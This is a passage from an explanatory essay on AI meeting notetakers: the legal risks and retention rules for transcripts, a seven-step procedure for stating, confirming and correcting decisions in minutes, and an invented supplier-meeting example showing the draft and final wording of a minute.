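The case against is that a recording or its transcript is a second account of the meeting, which the other side in a lawsuit can demand. Human minutes are selective, whereas a transcript, as PYMNTS points out, includes jokes, offhand remarks and statements the speaker quickly corrected. Some corporate lawyers now remove notetakers from calls for this reason. Directors who expect a stranger to read every word may also speak less freely. In 2019, the two Australian bodies warned that minutes with transcript-level detail "may stifle healthy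 boardroom debate", according to MinterEllison's *The AICD and the Governance Institute share their perspective on minute taking*.

A common compromise is to delete the recording after the minutes are approved. LALC's *Council Procedures*, guidance for local councils in England, lets a council do this once the chair has signed the minutes, unless it has agreed to keep recordings longer. The recording is then available to check any mistakes people notice before approval. But some mistakes are noticed only when somebody acts on the minutes, so keeping the recording for one more meeting would be safer.

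An organization should delete the recording, the transcript and the recap on the same date. If it deletes only the audio, it keeps the AI's version of the meeting but loses the means to show any errors in it.

Deletion has legal limits too. Debevoise reminds companies that they may have to preserve AI-generated material for litigation. Clifford Chance warns that AI transcripts or summaries of board meetings could count as records that British companies must keep under section 248. If they do, a company would be breaking the law by routinely deleting them and would have to keep ten years of its directors' conversations. A company should get advice on this before it turns on the software. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland published guidance for boards that covers retention.

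Public bodies that already film their meetings have less to lose by keeping the video, since anyone could have watched the discussion.

### A procedure, step by step

The early steps of the procedure below come from the Quakers and the later ones from Robert's Rules. Before the meeting, the group should tell everyone what software is running and make one person responsible for the minutes. Le and Kunz's experiments on accountability support giving one person that responsibility.

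1. **The chair states each decision aloud, with its conditions and the name of whoever will carry it out.** Kim and Shah's volunteers often left with differing accounts of what they had decided, so the group needs to hear the same sentence before it moves on. This should help the software as well. "Tom will prepare the contract" names Tom even if diarization fails, and a condition is harder to lose when it's in the same sentence as the decision. The evidence that the problem exists is good, but no experiment seems to have tested this remedy with AI notetakers.

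2. **The people present confirm the statement out loud.** The chair should ask anyone who raised a doubt, and anyone on the phone, by name. An audio recording misses nods, and Shao's puzzle groups show why silence isn't enough. If the group votes on a motion, the vote does this job. Asking people by name is a matter of judgement, though Quakers have long experience of something similar.

3. **The person responsible puts the agreed wording in the draft and links it to the recording.** The link should run from the proposal to the confirmation. If the chair forgot to state a decision, the participants should write down what they remember before they see the machine's version. The memory experiments support that order. The value of links is a judgement, since nobody has measured how many errors they help reviewers catch.

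4. **Everyone named in the draft confirms their own tasks, conditions and dissent, ideally within a day or two.** In Asthana and colleagues' small study, people were good at noticing mistakes about themselves. No reply shouldn't count as accepting a task. People who disagreed should be able to choose whether the minutes name them, which is a judgement about fairness.

5. **Absent members receive the draft too, and every page says that it's a draft.** The City of Norwich, in Connecticut, puts a notice to this effect on its *Agenda Center* (2026) page: until approved, minutes are drafts and subject to correction. Absentees are the people most likely to act on a wrong draft, because they have nothing else to go on. This step is also a judgement. The notice may stop somebody from signing a contract too early.

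6. **The person responsible logs each correction.** An entry needs the old wording, the new wording, who asked for the change, and whether the recording or the participants' agreement supports it. Everyone can then see why an item changed. After a few months, the log would also give the organization something most workplace trials lacked, a count of its notetaker's errors. It is one more document that a court might demand, so the entries should be short and factual. No study supports this step directly.

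7. **The group approves the minutes at its next meeting, and the chair signs them.** This is where the draft becomes minutes of record. If people now find that they meant different things, they should take a new decision and record it in the new minutes. Rewording the old ones would make the record show an agreement that didn't exist at the time. This step rests on law and established rules more than on experiments.

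No study has tested the whole sequence, and a weekly team meeting doesn't need all of it. The first two steps are probably the most useful for the time they take. If each decision takes half a minute to state and confirm, four decisions would add two minutes to a meeting.

### The corrected supplier minute

Dana never stated a decision at the supplier meeting, so the person responsible has to start from the recording. A corrected minute might read:

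> **New supplier.** Dana asked whether to switch to the new supplier from March. Tom supported the switch and offered to handle the contract. Mei supported it only if the security review clears. Luis was not convinced on price but said he would not block the switch. The team will discuss price next week.

This entry is longer than Robert's Rules recommends because the team adopted nothing that could replace the discussion. It avoids "decided" and "agreed", so both careful readers could accept it, though they disagreed about whether the team had made a decision. If all four confirm that they understood the switch would go ahead as long as the review clears, the person responsible could shorten the entry to say that the team is prepared to switch if the review clears and will discuss price next week. Tom, Mei and Luis each check the sentence about themselves. The log records that Dana's name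 came off the contract because Tom makes the offer in the recording.

The following week, the team discusses price, and Dana tries the first step. "We're switching in March if the security review clears," she says. "Tom prepares the contract now and signs it once the review has cleared. And the review is with..." Nobody answers, because nobody had taken it on. Mei offers to arrange it. Dana repeats the decision with Mei's name in it and asks each of the others, including Luis on the phone, whether that's right. They say yes, and Luis asks for his view on the price to go in the minutes. In this invented ending, the minute reads:

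> **New supplier.** The team agreed to switch to the new supplier in March if the security review clears. Mei will arrange the review and report the result. Tom will prepare the contract now and sign it only after the review has cleared. Luis accepted the decision but considers the price too high.
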